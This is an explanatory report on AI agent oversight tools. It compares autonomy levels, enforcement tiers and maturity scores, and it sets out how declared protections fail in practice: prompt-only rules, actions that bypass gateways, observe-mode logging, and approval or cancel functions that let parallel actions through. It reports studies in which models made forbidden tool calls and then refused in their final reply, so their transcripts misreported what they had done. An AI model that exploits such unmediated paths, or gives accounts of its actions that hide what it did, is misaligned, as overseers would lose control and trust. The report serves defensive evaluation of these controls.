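# Declared Safety Levels and Observed Protection in AI Agent Oversight Tools

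## What do autonomy levels, enforcement tiers and maturity scores claim?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Many calls only read data, but others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a sent email or a payment.

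The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A tool's publisher runs a server that lists and describes the available tools, and the agent's program reads the list and sends its calls in a common format. An operator can therefore give one agent tools from many publishers without writing or inspecting any of them. The publisher can also attach tool annotations, which are labels stating, for instance, that a tool only reads data.

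An oversight tool is software that monitors or restricts an agent's actions, or holds them for approval. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks the calls that pass through it. A guardrail screens text or proposed actions for anything the operator has forbidden. A sandbox confines the agent's code to an isolated environment, and an approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. Many of these controls can run in observe mode, which records violations but lets them through, or in enforce mode, which blocks them, so the choice of mode may determine whether a product prevents any violations.

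Vendors and operators often summarise these arrangements with a number, such as level 3, tier T2 or maturity 4, but these numbers belong to different kinds of scale. An autonomy level describes how much a person does while the agent works, an enforcement tier describes what a control does to an action, and a maturity score rates an organisation's processes. A higher autonomy level usually means less human control, whereas a higher enforcement tier means more.

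### How much the person does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution; can edit the plan or take over at any time |
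| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads; may have no way to take over directly |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers: missing credentials, failures, sign-off on consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; the only control is an emergency off-switch |

To show that the level is a choice, they describe how one agent would behave at each of the five levels with the same model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. So an autonomy level alone doesn't indicate how much damage an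 agent could do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates in its web edition. These digital documents would set the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its environment. The developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, for example if the agent moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, and the developer would then have to renew it.

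Their proposal for testing an agent's level is more tentative. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and the log of that help determines its level. But an agent can need help either because a gate is holding it back or because the task is too hard, and it is being restrained only in the first case. The success threshold doesn't distinguish the two cases, though the logs might. Confusing them is common in the field. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

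### A form borrowed from driving

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The framework itself uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published it in January 2014. SAE took most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level.

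At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 system does all the driving but needs a person to take over when it signals. A level 4 system handles its own failures within stated conditions, and a level 5 system does so wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive.

In SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a driving automation level expresses what the manufacturer intended. The relevant clause, whose heading begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", explains that no complete set of tests can conclusively verify a feature's level. Poor performance therefore does not automatically change the level. If the person in the driver's seat of a level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at level 3 and the sleeper is still, by definition, the one ready to take over. A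 level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not drop to level 4. Similarly, in the standard's international counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining the automation level of their own vehicles under the SAE definitions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The road-safety regulator would review each designation and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.

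The standard is meant to give engineers, lawyers and the public a common vocabulary for who is supposed to do what, so none of this is a defect in it. SAE International warns that the levels impose no requirements, that level 4 is not "better" than level 3, and that describing most features accurately requires both the level and the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for. The numbers become misleading when someone borrows them without the conditions and treats them as evidence of protection.

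For coding agents, *Soei* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite of the SAE rule. An agent earns each of five levels for a class of tasks by meeting measured targets. It loses the level automatically when later test runs or production data get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's case for agent levels

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels for agents on the SAE model. Jim Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance. He argues mainly that companies need shared terms. "AI agent" can mean a chatbot whose suggestions a person reviews or a system that changes production software without anyone's consent, and without shared terms a company can hardly explain to its board or its insurer which one it has. He also wants oversight to increase with the level.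 Level 1 might need a business owner's approval and a yearly review; level 4 should need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review.

At level 0 of Reavis's scale, the system only informs. At level 1, a person approves each action, and at level 2, a person approves a whole plan. At level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries and escalates anything beyond them. At level 4, people watch for anomalies and intervene. At level 5, the agent directs itself, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any business today.

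These numbers do not carry over to other scales. For example, a customer complaints agent might read tickets, look up orders and send status e-mails on its own, while an approval gate holds every refund. It is probably at level 3 on Reavis's scale, but Feng and colleagues would probably call it L4, because the employee only signs off consequential actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale from A0 to A4, which it explicitly does not present as universal. The same agent would be at A2 on that scale if only refunds count as consequential. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has levels from A1 to A5 that concern how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, so the agent's level would depend on a management decision. "Level 3" in a product brochure therefore means almost nothing unless the vendor names the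 scale.

Reavis departs from the SAE model by requiring that autonomy boundaries be "technically enforced, not just policy-documented". He argues that a policy confining an agent to development systems means nothing if the agent can still reach production. He estimates, from conversations with practitioners and industry surveys, that most organisations that deploy agents have neither a formal classification nor technical enforcement of the boundaries. He leaves open how an auditor would verify a claimed level.

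A later white paper from the Cloud Security Alliance applied the idea to ten incidents and concluded that the agents involved ran at levels 3 to 5 with controls too weak for level 2. The paper describes itself as unofficial, AI-assisted research. The incidents illustrate the kind of mismatch Reavis had in mind, but they were noticed because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common the mismatch is among agents that have caused no trouble.

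### What the control does to the action

Enforcement tiers start from the control rather than the person. A detailed example comes from Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, an Internet-Draft, which is the format for working documents at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is one individual's proposal and not a standard, and this version expired on 30 July 2026. Aylward assigns each agent a tier according to its potential for harm, its autonomy, the irreversibility of its actions and similar factors, and derives the controls from the tier. (The labels T0 to T4 also name autonomy tiers in an unrelated scheme, the Agent Reliability Profile.)

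| Tier | Examples | Where the control runs | Approval | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 Minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software check | Audit only | Every 24 hours |
| T1 Low | Coding assistants | Software check plus audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2 Medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified or trusted hardware | Asynchronous, 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
| T3 High | Critical infrastructure | Several kinds of trusted hardware | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
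| T4 Restricted | Weaponised systems | Isolated from networks, several parties | Human in the loop | Real time |

The table relies on a component called the kernel, which the agent is not supposed to be able to modify. The kernel intercepts each critical operation and looks for a stored policy that permits it. If it finds none, it asks an outside authority, which can allow the action, deny it or defer it to a person. At T3 and T4 the operation waits for the answer, while at T1 and T2 the request joins a queue and the kernel returns "pending". The kernel then enforces the decision and logs it. This design assumes complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the control.

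"Approval" here is mostly automated. Nobody can review a request in 100 milliseconds, so at T3 software has to give the routine answer, and a person sees only what the authority escalates. A buyer would be right to read "synchronous approval" as a human approval gate only at T4. Aylward's note to the table defines "approval" more narrowly as the authority's signed reply to a check-in, a short-lived token confirming that the agent is in a verified state. The note also describes the table as illustrative and tunable. T3 therefore specifies what should happen to an action, and an operator who adopts the label still has to show that it does happen.

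### How well the organisation runs its security

Maturity scores are further removed from any single action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades a company's AI security programme in twelve categories, such as governance, monitoring and incident response, on five levels from Initial to Efficient. Each category has one to three indicators per level from level 2 upwards. Meeting an indicator suggests that the company is at or near that level, and companies may substitute their own indicators if these represent the same level. The Alliance suggests starting with a self-assessment of about thirty minutes and advises most companies against aiming for level 5 in most categories.

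The Alliance says that the model rates the programme, and that a different instrument assesses whether a particular AI project is secure. A company could correctly report level 4 in monitoring and still run an agent whose refunds nobody checks. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports that the overall structure drew more than 600 public comments, but that the indicators had not yet gone through public review when the model came out.

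### Two meanings of "attestation"

Vendors often support a level or score with an "attestation". In auditing, an attestation is an accountant's or assessor's signed opinion on an organisation's controls. It rests on the signer's professional judgement after reviewing documents, settings and samples of records.

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed cryptographic proof of which program ran. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a protected key, and a remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's published credentials. Aylward requires this from T2 upwards. At T3 and T4, it requires proofs from at least two different kinds of hardware, so breaking one would not be enough for an attacker.

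A hardware signature can identify the program that handled a given refund, which an auditor's opinion does not, but it doesn't show whether the program's rules are any good. The Cloud Security Alliance uses "attests" more loosely, for an AI provider that reports on its own controls by filling in a questionnaire. To interpret an attestation, a reader needs to know who or what signed it and what the signer examined.

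### Declared, configured and effective level

The invented case of the complaints agent shows the difference between three values that a single label tends to combine. It uses Reavis's scale, where a lower number means more human control.

The vendor's product sheet lists the agent at level 1, where a person approves every action. This is the declared level, the one a vendor or operator says applies. The operator finds the approvals tedious and sets the gate to release e-mails and refunds of up to $50, and to hold larger refunds. The agent now acts alone within boundaries, which is level 3. This is the configured level, the one the running system's settings would give if every control worked. Some weeks later the payment provider renames its refund function. The gate no longer detects it, and large refunds go out without review until someone notices them in the accounts. People are at best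 watching for anomalies, so the agent is at level 4 for refunds. This is the effective level, the one supported by the system's observed or tested behaviour.

Nobody in this example has lied. The product sheet may have been accurate for the default settings, and the operator's settings still show a $50 limit. Finding the third value requires comparing the payments with the approvals, and the result applies only to the actions and period examined. In a month without large refunds, the same comparison would not establish that value.

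Researchers sometimes infer a level from behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed the agents it studied at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale. The agents sent e-mails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, which level 3 requires. The paper states that the agents "appear to operate" at level 2, which is suitably cautious wording for an inference from limited observations.

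## How does a declared level come apart from what is enforced?

In the hypothetical complaints case, large refunds escaped review because the payment provider had renamed a function. A later change like this is one of at least six ways a declared level can fail. Several can occur in one deployment, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### The agent is only asked to comply

Suppose the operator of the complaints agent writes "never refund more than $50 without approval" into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads with every task, but installs no gate. The operator's documents can list approval for large refunds, but if the model proposes a $400 refund anyway, the program pays it without approval.

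In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call compliance voluntary when the agent calls the policy check and can skip it. They call it enforced when every proposed action must pass the check before it runs. They argue that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. They class checks built into the agent's own program as self-regulation, because the organisation cannot audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent.

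Their formal account explains why a prompt differs in kind from a gate. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s* the action it now proposes, and Σ a shared record of what other agents have done. The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. Identical inputs always give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. An ordinary access permission is a crude policy of this kind: it typically looks only at who is asking and at the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. A prompt is not a policy in this sense at all. It changes the text from which the model generates its next action, which makes forbidden proposals rarer, but nothing evaluates a proposal once the model has made it. If a prompt cut forbidden refunds to one in 200, an agent handling 2,000 large claims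 a month would still pay about ten of them.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much prompts change model behaviour. They gave six models, all current in February 2026, simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They then asked for data that was off limits under the rules, sometimes plainly and sometimes with manipulative framing. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool call in 31% of these interactions. This figure rose to 73% when the prompt included a paragraph telling the model to verify authorisation before acting, and fell to 16% when it instead included a paragraph encouraging tool use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 80%, 95% and 74%.

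The safety paragraph helped every model considerably, but GPT-5.2 still attempted something forbidden in more than a quarter of the interactions. Because the requests were mostly adversarial, these rates don't estimate failures in ordinary use. They also partly reflect how readily a model uses tools. Among neutral-prompt interactions with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

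The model's replies are also poor evidence of compliance. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 interactions, but in 211 of them it had already made a forbidden call. An operator who counted refusals in the transcripts would have recorded all 211 as successes.

### Some actions take a route the control does not see

Suppose the operator installs a real gate on the refund tool, but also lets the agent edit a spreadsheet of customer credits that the finance system pays out every night. The gate holds refunds, but it either treats a credit typed into the spreadsheet as an ordinary file edit or doesn't detect it.

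The deployment lacks complete mediation, one of the eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the principle as: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A gate that checks 99 refunds out of 100 correctly may be useful, but the operator cannot say that large refunds need approval.

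*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) restates the condition for agents, calling mediation complete only if the agent has no other way to act. It counts every process that runs on the agent's behalf as part of the agent, including the model, the code that drives it and anything either one starts. Under a narrower definition, a vendor could truthfully report that all the model's tool calls pass through the gateway even though a program the model launched bypasses it.

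A strict-sounding rule has no effect on operations that bypass the control enforcing it. Many products advertise "default deny", meaning that they refuse any operation unless a rule allows it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that default deny does not apply to operations outside the enforcement point, because no decision is made about them. It proposes an audit that lists every path by which the agent could change something outside its boundary.

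The system in *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) intercepts an agent's action before it takes effect, converts it into a common format, whether it is a screen tap or a tool call, and checks it against shared rules and the session history. The paper is unusually explicit that the guarantee covers only actions routed through instrumented components, meaning controllers and wrappers with interception built in. Actions that bypass those components, in the paper's words, "are not mediated".

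On a public set of 1,220 recorded cases, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 1.96% of safe ones. Every case in that set presents a pending action to the checker, so the 96.59% is a detection rate only for actions that reach the checker. In a live trial on a simulated Android phone, two of 100 runs left no usable record at the checkpoint, and Chen and colleagues computed their results on the other 98. This is a reasonable way to test a checker, but a company that quoted the 96.59% as its level of protection would be assuming that all of its agent's actions reach the checker. To establish coverage, someone has to count independently how many do.

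A claim of complete coverage can turn out to be overstated when someone counts the paths. Son (2026) built a gateway into the core of an experimental operating system, and an early version of the paper, *Governed MCP*, claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". The revised version gives a new count of 59 paths, six of which reach protected resources without passing through the gateway. The other 53 pass through it, only read data, or touch nothing it governs. Few vendors publish a correction like this. The revised count is far more useful than the original claim because a buyer can ask what the six paths are and when they will be closed.

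Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared what controls reported with what the operating system's kernel recorded. One setup combined an agent program's own permission checks with the gateway module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Its controls evaluated every tool call, but eight of the 15 test actions took effect without any policy evaluation. Toyoda, Leung and U chose the 15 actions to exercise different routes, so eight in 15 isn't an estimate for real traffic.

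### The control runs in observe mode

In observe mode, the gate logs that it would have refused the $400 refund, but the customer still receives the money. The log can look much like one from a working control, with timestamps, rule names and a count of violations.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation from enforcement, which such a log conflates. Mediation means that the system sees the action and evaluates the rules, while enforcement means that it blocks, alters or reverses something. The paper defends watching even where nobody intends to block, because later decisions may depend on what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues add that reviewing logs afterwards is the only option when a company uses somebody else's agent service and receives records but cannot intercept actions.

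Observe mode is also a sensible stage in a rollout. According to *ZeroGate* (2026), it can reveal missing connections, wrongly mapped actions and friction for staff, but it "cannot demonstrate prevented effects". The paper therefore advises operators who move to enforcement to test the connections across the whole deployment rather than only change the decision setting.

*Mind the GAP* compares the modes directly by running every scenario in three conditions. The unmonitored condition had no control in place. In observe mode, a set of rules logged forbidden calls but let them through without alerting the model. In enforce mode, the same rules blocked the calls, returned a denial and removed personal data from the tools' output. The experiment covered six models and six fields, with nine scenarios per field (two of them legitimate requests), three system prompts, two phrasings and three repetitions.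 Across the three conditions, this gave 17,496 planned runs, of which Cartagena and Teixeira analysed 17,420.

Under the neutral prompt, neither observe mode nor enforce mode detectably changed how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest gap from the unmonitored condition was 2.7 percentage points in observe mode and 4.5 points in enforce mode. Observe mode only logs calls silently, so its result is expected, but the result for enforce mode is more surprising. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 10 to 13 points or more, so a small deterrent effect remains possible.

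Enforcement reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. The researchers counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and planted personal data then appeared in its reply. Under the neutral prompt, enforce mode lowered the leak rate for all six models compared with no monitoring, by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7). Averaged over the three modes, GLM-4.7 leaked in 57% of neutral-prompt interactions. If it leaked as often in observe mode as with no monitoring, its enforce-mode rate was still about 36%. A product's claim to have an "enforce mode" therefore also needs testing.

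The experiment has two limitations. Its tools were simulated and returned data to any caller, whereas a real database might have refused. The same rules also both blocked the calls and scored them, so a harmful call the rules missed would count as safe in every mode. The rules flagged 3.8% of the legitimate interactions, and 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's. An operator who sees that many false alarms has an understandable reason to stay in observe mode longer than planned.

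### The feature exists but is off

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe a commercial case. HubSpot Breeze lets businesses build their own agents from templates, and by default an agent's actions require approval. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can run in the background without it. "Has approval gates" and "acts without approval" are both accurate descriptions of the product, and only the settings of a particular agent reveal which applies. (A gate that is on may still fail to hold an action, or pass one because the employee approves everything out of habit.)

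Even detailed product documents cannot establish which protections are turned on in a deployment. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026), which is much more specific than most marketing, compares the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free software package for controlling agents, with 19 headings from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A disclaimer at the top calls the document an internal self-assessment, not a certification or a third-party audit, and tells organisations to have qualified auditors assess their compliance.

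The assessment lists evidence under each heading, mostly source files and the names of components in them. Under the heading on risk-management policies, it lists more than ten policy engines and some policy templates, gives the grade "fully addressed" and reports "Gaps: None identified." It defines that grade as meaning that production-ready code with tests and documentation meets the requirement.

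With a file path, anyone can open the file, check that the component exists, run its tests and see what it does with a sample request. These checks show what the toolkit can do, but not whether a given company has installed the component, connected it to the refund tool and written a rule about refunds. They also don't show which enforcement mode the company is using. The same entry lists three modes (strict, permissive and audit) as a strength because they allow gradual rollout. Elsewhere, the assessment lists a "NoOpPolicyEvaluator" among the fallbacks; in programming, a no-op is an instruction that does nothing. Such a fallback can be legitimate, but an operator would want to know whether it is running.

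Another mismatch under that heading is that NIST asks whether an organisation has policies, while software can at most give it somewhere to keep them. Koch (2026) warns more generally, in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its running agent lacks meaningful controls. He distinguishes the objective (large refunds need authorisation), the technical control (an approval gate), the runtime guardrail (the subset of controls that intervene while the agent works) and the assurance evidence (records that the control ran and what effect it had). Microsoft's file list documents available controls, but a buyer needs records from their own system for assurance evidence.

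### Something changes after the level was assigned

An administrator replaces the complaints agent's expiring payment key with a new one that can also change customers' bank details. The gate still holds large refunds and the declared level is unchanged, but nobody considered changes to bank details when assigning that level.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. When an organisation registers an agent, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. At the start of each task, the policy engine recomputes the hash and rejects the agent if the two differ, so a revised prompt or an added tool forces a new registration. But the hash covers only the definition, so the check still passes if a provider updates a model without changing its name or the payment company widens the rights of an existing key. Some operators do not choose the model themselves.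 For example, Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot Breeze selects it automatically from OpenAI's range.

*Mind the GAP* illustrates how much such a change can matter. With the same tools, requests and neutral prompt, the share of interactions without a forbidden call ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test of an agent built on one model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same agent would be on another. It can also be hard to predict whether a change will make an agent more or less safe. The paragraph encouraging tool use made five of the models less safe, but it raised DeepSeek's figure from 21% to 50%, mainly because DeepSeek called fewer tools, which Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain.

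Changing the rules carries a similar risk. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAgentFlow on 30 cases involving rules added after deployment, and it handled 27 correctly. In the other three, the new rule had reached the running system but did not match actions as intended. An operator who checked only that the update had installed would have missed all three failures.

### An average hides one failed control

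Suppose the company scores ten controls on the complaints agent. Nine work perfectly, but the refund gate never holds anything, so every large refund goes out unreviewed. The average is still 90%, which sounds like a mature programme.

The formula that Kaptein and colleagues use to combine policies behaves differently. Where πᵢ is the probability that the proposed action breaks policy i, the combined score is

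v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If nine policies are at 0 and one is at 1, the average is 0.1 but v is 1, which means the action is certain to break a rule. For intermediate values, the formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies fail independently, and related controls often don't. If one control has failed outright, v is 1 whether or not the failures are independent.

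Measured results show the same problem in a less extreme form. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% under the neutral prompt combines 98% in employment scenarios with 49% in software infrastructure, where the tools handled passwords and configuration. An operator planning to use it for infrastructure work would learn very little from the 80%. On the simulated phone, OpenAgentFlow judged 90.82% of the traced cases correctly overall but blocked only 82.50% of the attacks. The overall figure was higher because it included harmless cases, which OpenAgentFlow seldom got wrong.

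Microsoft's assessment uses grades instead of measurements, and a heading can receive the top grade despite having a gap. The scorecard reports 12 headings fully addressed, seven partially addressed and no gaps, although its rows add up to 13 and six. A later part of the document lists eight gaps. The scorecard can still report none because it counts a gap only where no code or documentation addresses a heading at all. One of the eight gaps falls under a heading with the top grade. The toolkit keeps its record of an agent's normal behaviour only in memory and loses it when the session ends. This gap matters more than the total number of gaps to a company that relies on detecting unusual behaviour over weeks.

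### How much public documents reveal

Buyers usually begin with published documents. The 2025 AI Agent Index records what those documents contained for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields per agent from public material and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

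An autonomy level could usually be inferred, but often only as a range. Using the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, the index places chat assistants mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms are at L1 or L2 while someone designs an agent, and often at L3 to L5 once the agent runs. Within one chat product, an ordinary conversation may be L1 and a long research task L3 to L5. A single level for a product will therefore be wrong for some of its uses.

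Information about the controls is less complete. According to the index, three developer tools require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents require approval only for the riskiest steps, such as payments. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, and six provide summaries of their reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four autonomous agents have none. Across eight safety-related fields per agent, 135 of 240 entries contain no public information.

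A control may exist even if its field is empty, because a company may have good private documentation. The researchers therefore marked "none found" separately from confirmed absence. A filled field records what a developer published, not what a deployed agent did. The index is therefore strong evidence about transparency, but only weak evidence of whether protection is present or absent.

### Why levels are still useful for design

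A defender of levels can accept all of this and reply that levels have a different purpose, which is to specify, before there is any operation to observe, what engineers should build. SAE International's driving levels work this way.

Koch builds on this reply and thinks governance standards should guide where each control goes: into the system's architecture, into checks while the agent runs, into human review or into later audit. A requirement suits a runtime check when software can observe the relevant facts before the agent acts, the rule is clear-cut and a mistake is hard to undo. In his example of a purchasing agent, "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" meets these conditions, while he assigns "Supplier ranking should remain fair" to design, audit and human review. Each control then becomes a record with seven parts: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, the conditions,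 the decision, the evidence to keep and the person accountable. For the complaints agent, that would turn "level 1" into something like "the agent may issue a refund above $50 only after an employee approves it; the approval log is the evidence; the head of customer service is responsible".

Koch offers a method and a worked example but no trial, so we don't yet know whether teams that use the method end up with better-placed controls. The reply seems right to me about design, and declaring a level also helps with detection. An unreviewed $400 refund becomes a discrepancy that an auditor can look for only once the operator has declared that a person approves every large refund.

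## Do "approve", "cancel" and "time out" stop an agent's actions?

Suppose the operator of the complaints agent has avoided all of these problems. The gate covers every refund, runs in enforce mode and holds anything above $50. Whether the agent stops still depends on its framework, the software library that runs its steps and tool calls and supplies the approve, reject, cancel and time-limit functions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested those functions in six widely used open-source frameworks, counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately. All six failed at least one test, but not all failed the same ones, and the most serious failure is probably rare in everyday use.

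### What an operator expects

Khan holds the frameworks to four conditions:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run resumes from a saved point.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

The first two follow fairly naturally from how vendors describe their products. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the manual page for LangGraph's pause function, describes it as a way to "pause graph execution" (the graph is the developer's map of the agent's steps). It lists financial transactions among the critical actions to pause for. OpenAI tells developers that when the model wants to use a sensitive tool, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Both phrases suggest that the whole run waits, not just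 part of it.

Vendors make weaker promises about preventing repeated actions. LangChain warns that a resumed step starts again from the beginning, and advises developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. LlamaIndex gives a similar warning about any step still running when the program saved its state. A duplicate refund may therefore surprise the operator even though it is consistent with the documentation.

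"Cancel" can be even weaker. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the stop controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols, using their documentation and released code. Under MCP, cancelling is only a request, because the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

### Tests without a model

Khan wrote small programs that run a workflow in the real framework without a language model. A script chooses the tool calls, so a model's odd decision cannot cause a failure. Each tool adds a line to a log instead of making a real payment. Khan defined in advance which log entries would count as a violation. In the cancellation test, for example, the program starts a slow tool, cancels the run, waits for the framework to report the cancellation, and then checks whether the tool's entry still appears in the log.

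Each verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments. A log entry is a crude stand-in for a payment, and Khan concedes that it might miss some protection inside a framework. In one demonstration on LangGraph, he used a real web request, which reached the receiving server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

### The approval pauses only one branch

Suppose a customer claims a $400 refund, and the model makes two tool calls in one turn, one to pay the refund and one to e-mail the customer that the money is coming. The framework starts both calls as parallel branches of the same step. The refund branch stops at the approval gate, but the e-mail branch has no gate, so the e-mail goes out. The framework waits until the step ends before returning control to the program that shows the approval request to an employee. The employee rejects the refund, so it isn't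 paid, but the customer already has a written promise of $400.

The payment itself can also run in parallel with the approval question. If a developer puts them in separate branches instead of placing the payment after the question, the money is sent before the employee has seen the request. Khan argues only that an operator who requires approval for an irreversible action expects that action to wait, not that parallel branches should always wait for each other. By this standard, the payment is a clear failure, but the e-mail is a failure only if the operator meant the approval to cover it too.

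Every framework that has a gate before the action failed this test. A faster response from the employee would not help, because the parallel action finishes within the step that triggered the pause. On LangGraph, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each setting, and the action went through every time.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during the approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancel | Action lands after timeout |
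|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes from a worker thread; no from asynchronous code | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread; no from asynchronous code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread; no from asynchronous code | No |
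| CrewAI | Not comparable | Not tested | Yes from a worker thread | No, but the error comes only after the action has landed |

The table has no column for rejection because that failure follows from the first one. Rejecting the parallel action has no effect once it has run.

The cancellation results depend on how a developer wrote the tool. Asynchronous code regularly hands control back to the framework, which can stop it at those points. A worker thread runs separately within the same program and continues after the rest of the run has ended. In Python, the same tool therefore stopped when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code but went ahead when he wrote it to run in a worker thread. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code went ahead. A developer who rewrites the refund tool for speed could change what "cancel" does without touching any oversight setting.

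Frameworks can avoid these failures. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks save the results of completed work along with the paused run, and LlamaIndex restores its progress from saved state, so none of the three repeated an action. OpenAI's framework also raises an error before the agent runs if a developer sets a time limit on a tool that the framework could not interrupt. The time-limit failures for the Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework are weaker evidence than the others. Neither had its own time limit for a whole run, so Khan put a deadline in the surrounding program, and the two "yes" entries partly reflect that setup.

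The approval test excludes CrewAI because its human-input feature asks for comments after the tool has run, so there is no approval gate for a parallel action to bypass. This exclusion is no reassurance to operators, since a review that follows a refund cannot prevent it. Khan tested version 1.15.1. Zhan and colleagues list a hook in version 1.15.28 that runs before a tool call, although some errors in the hook let the call go ahead.

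### Where the leak occurs in a workflow

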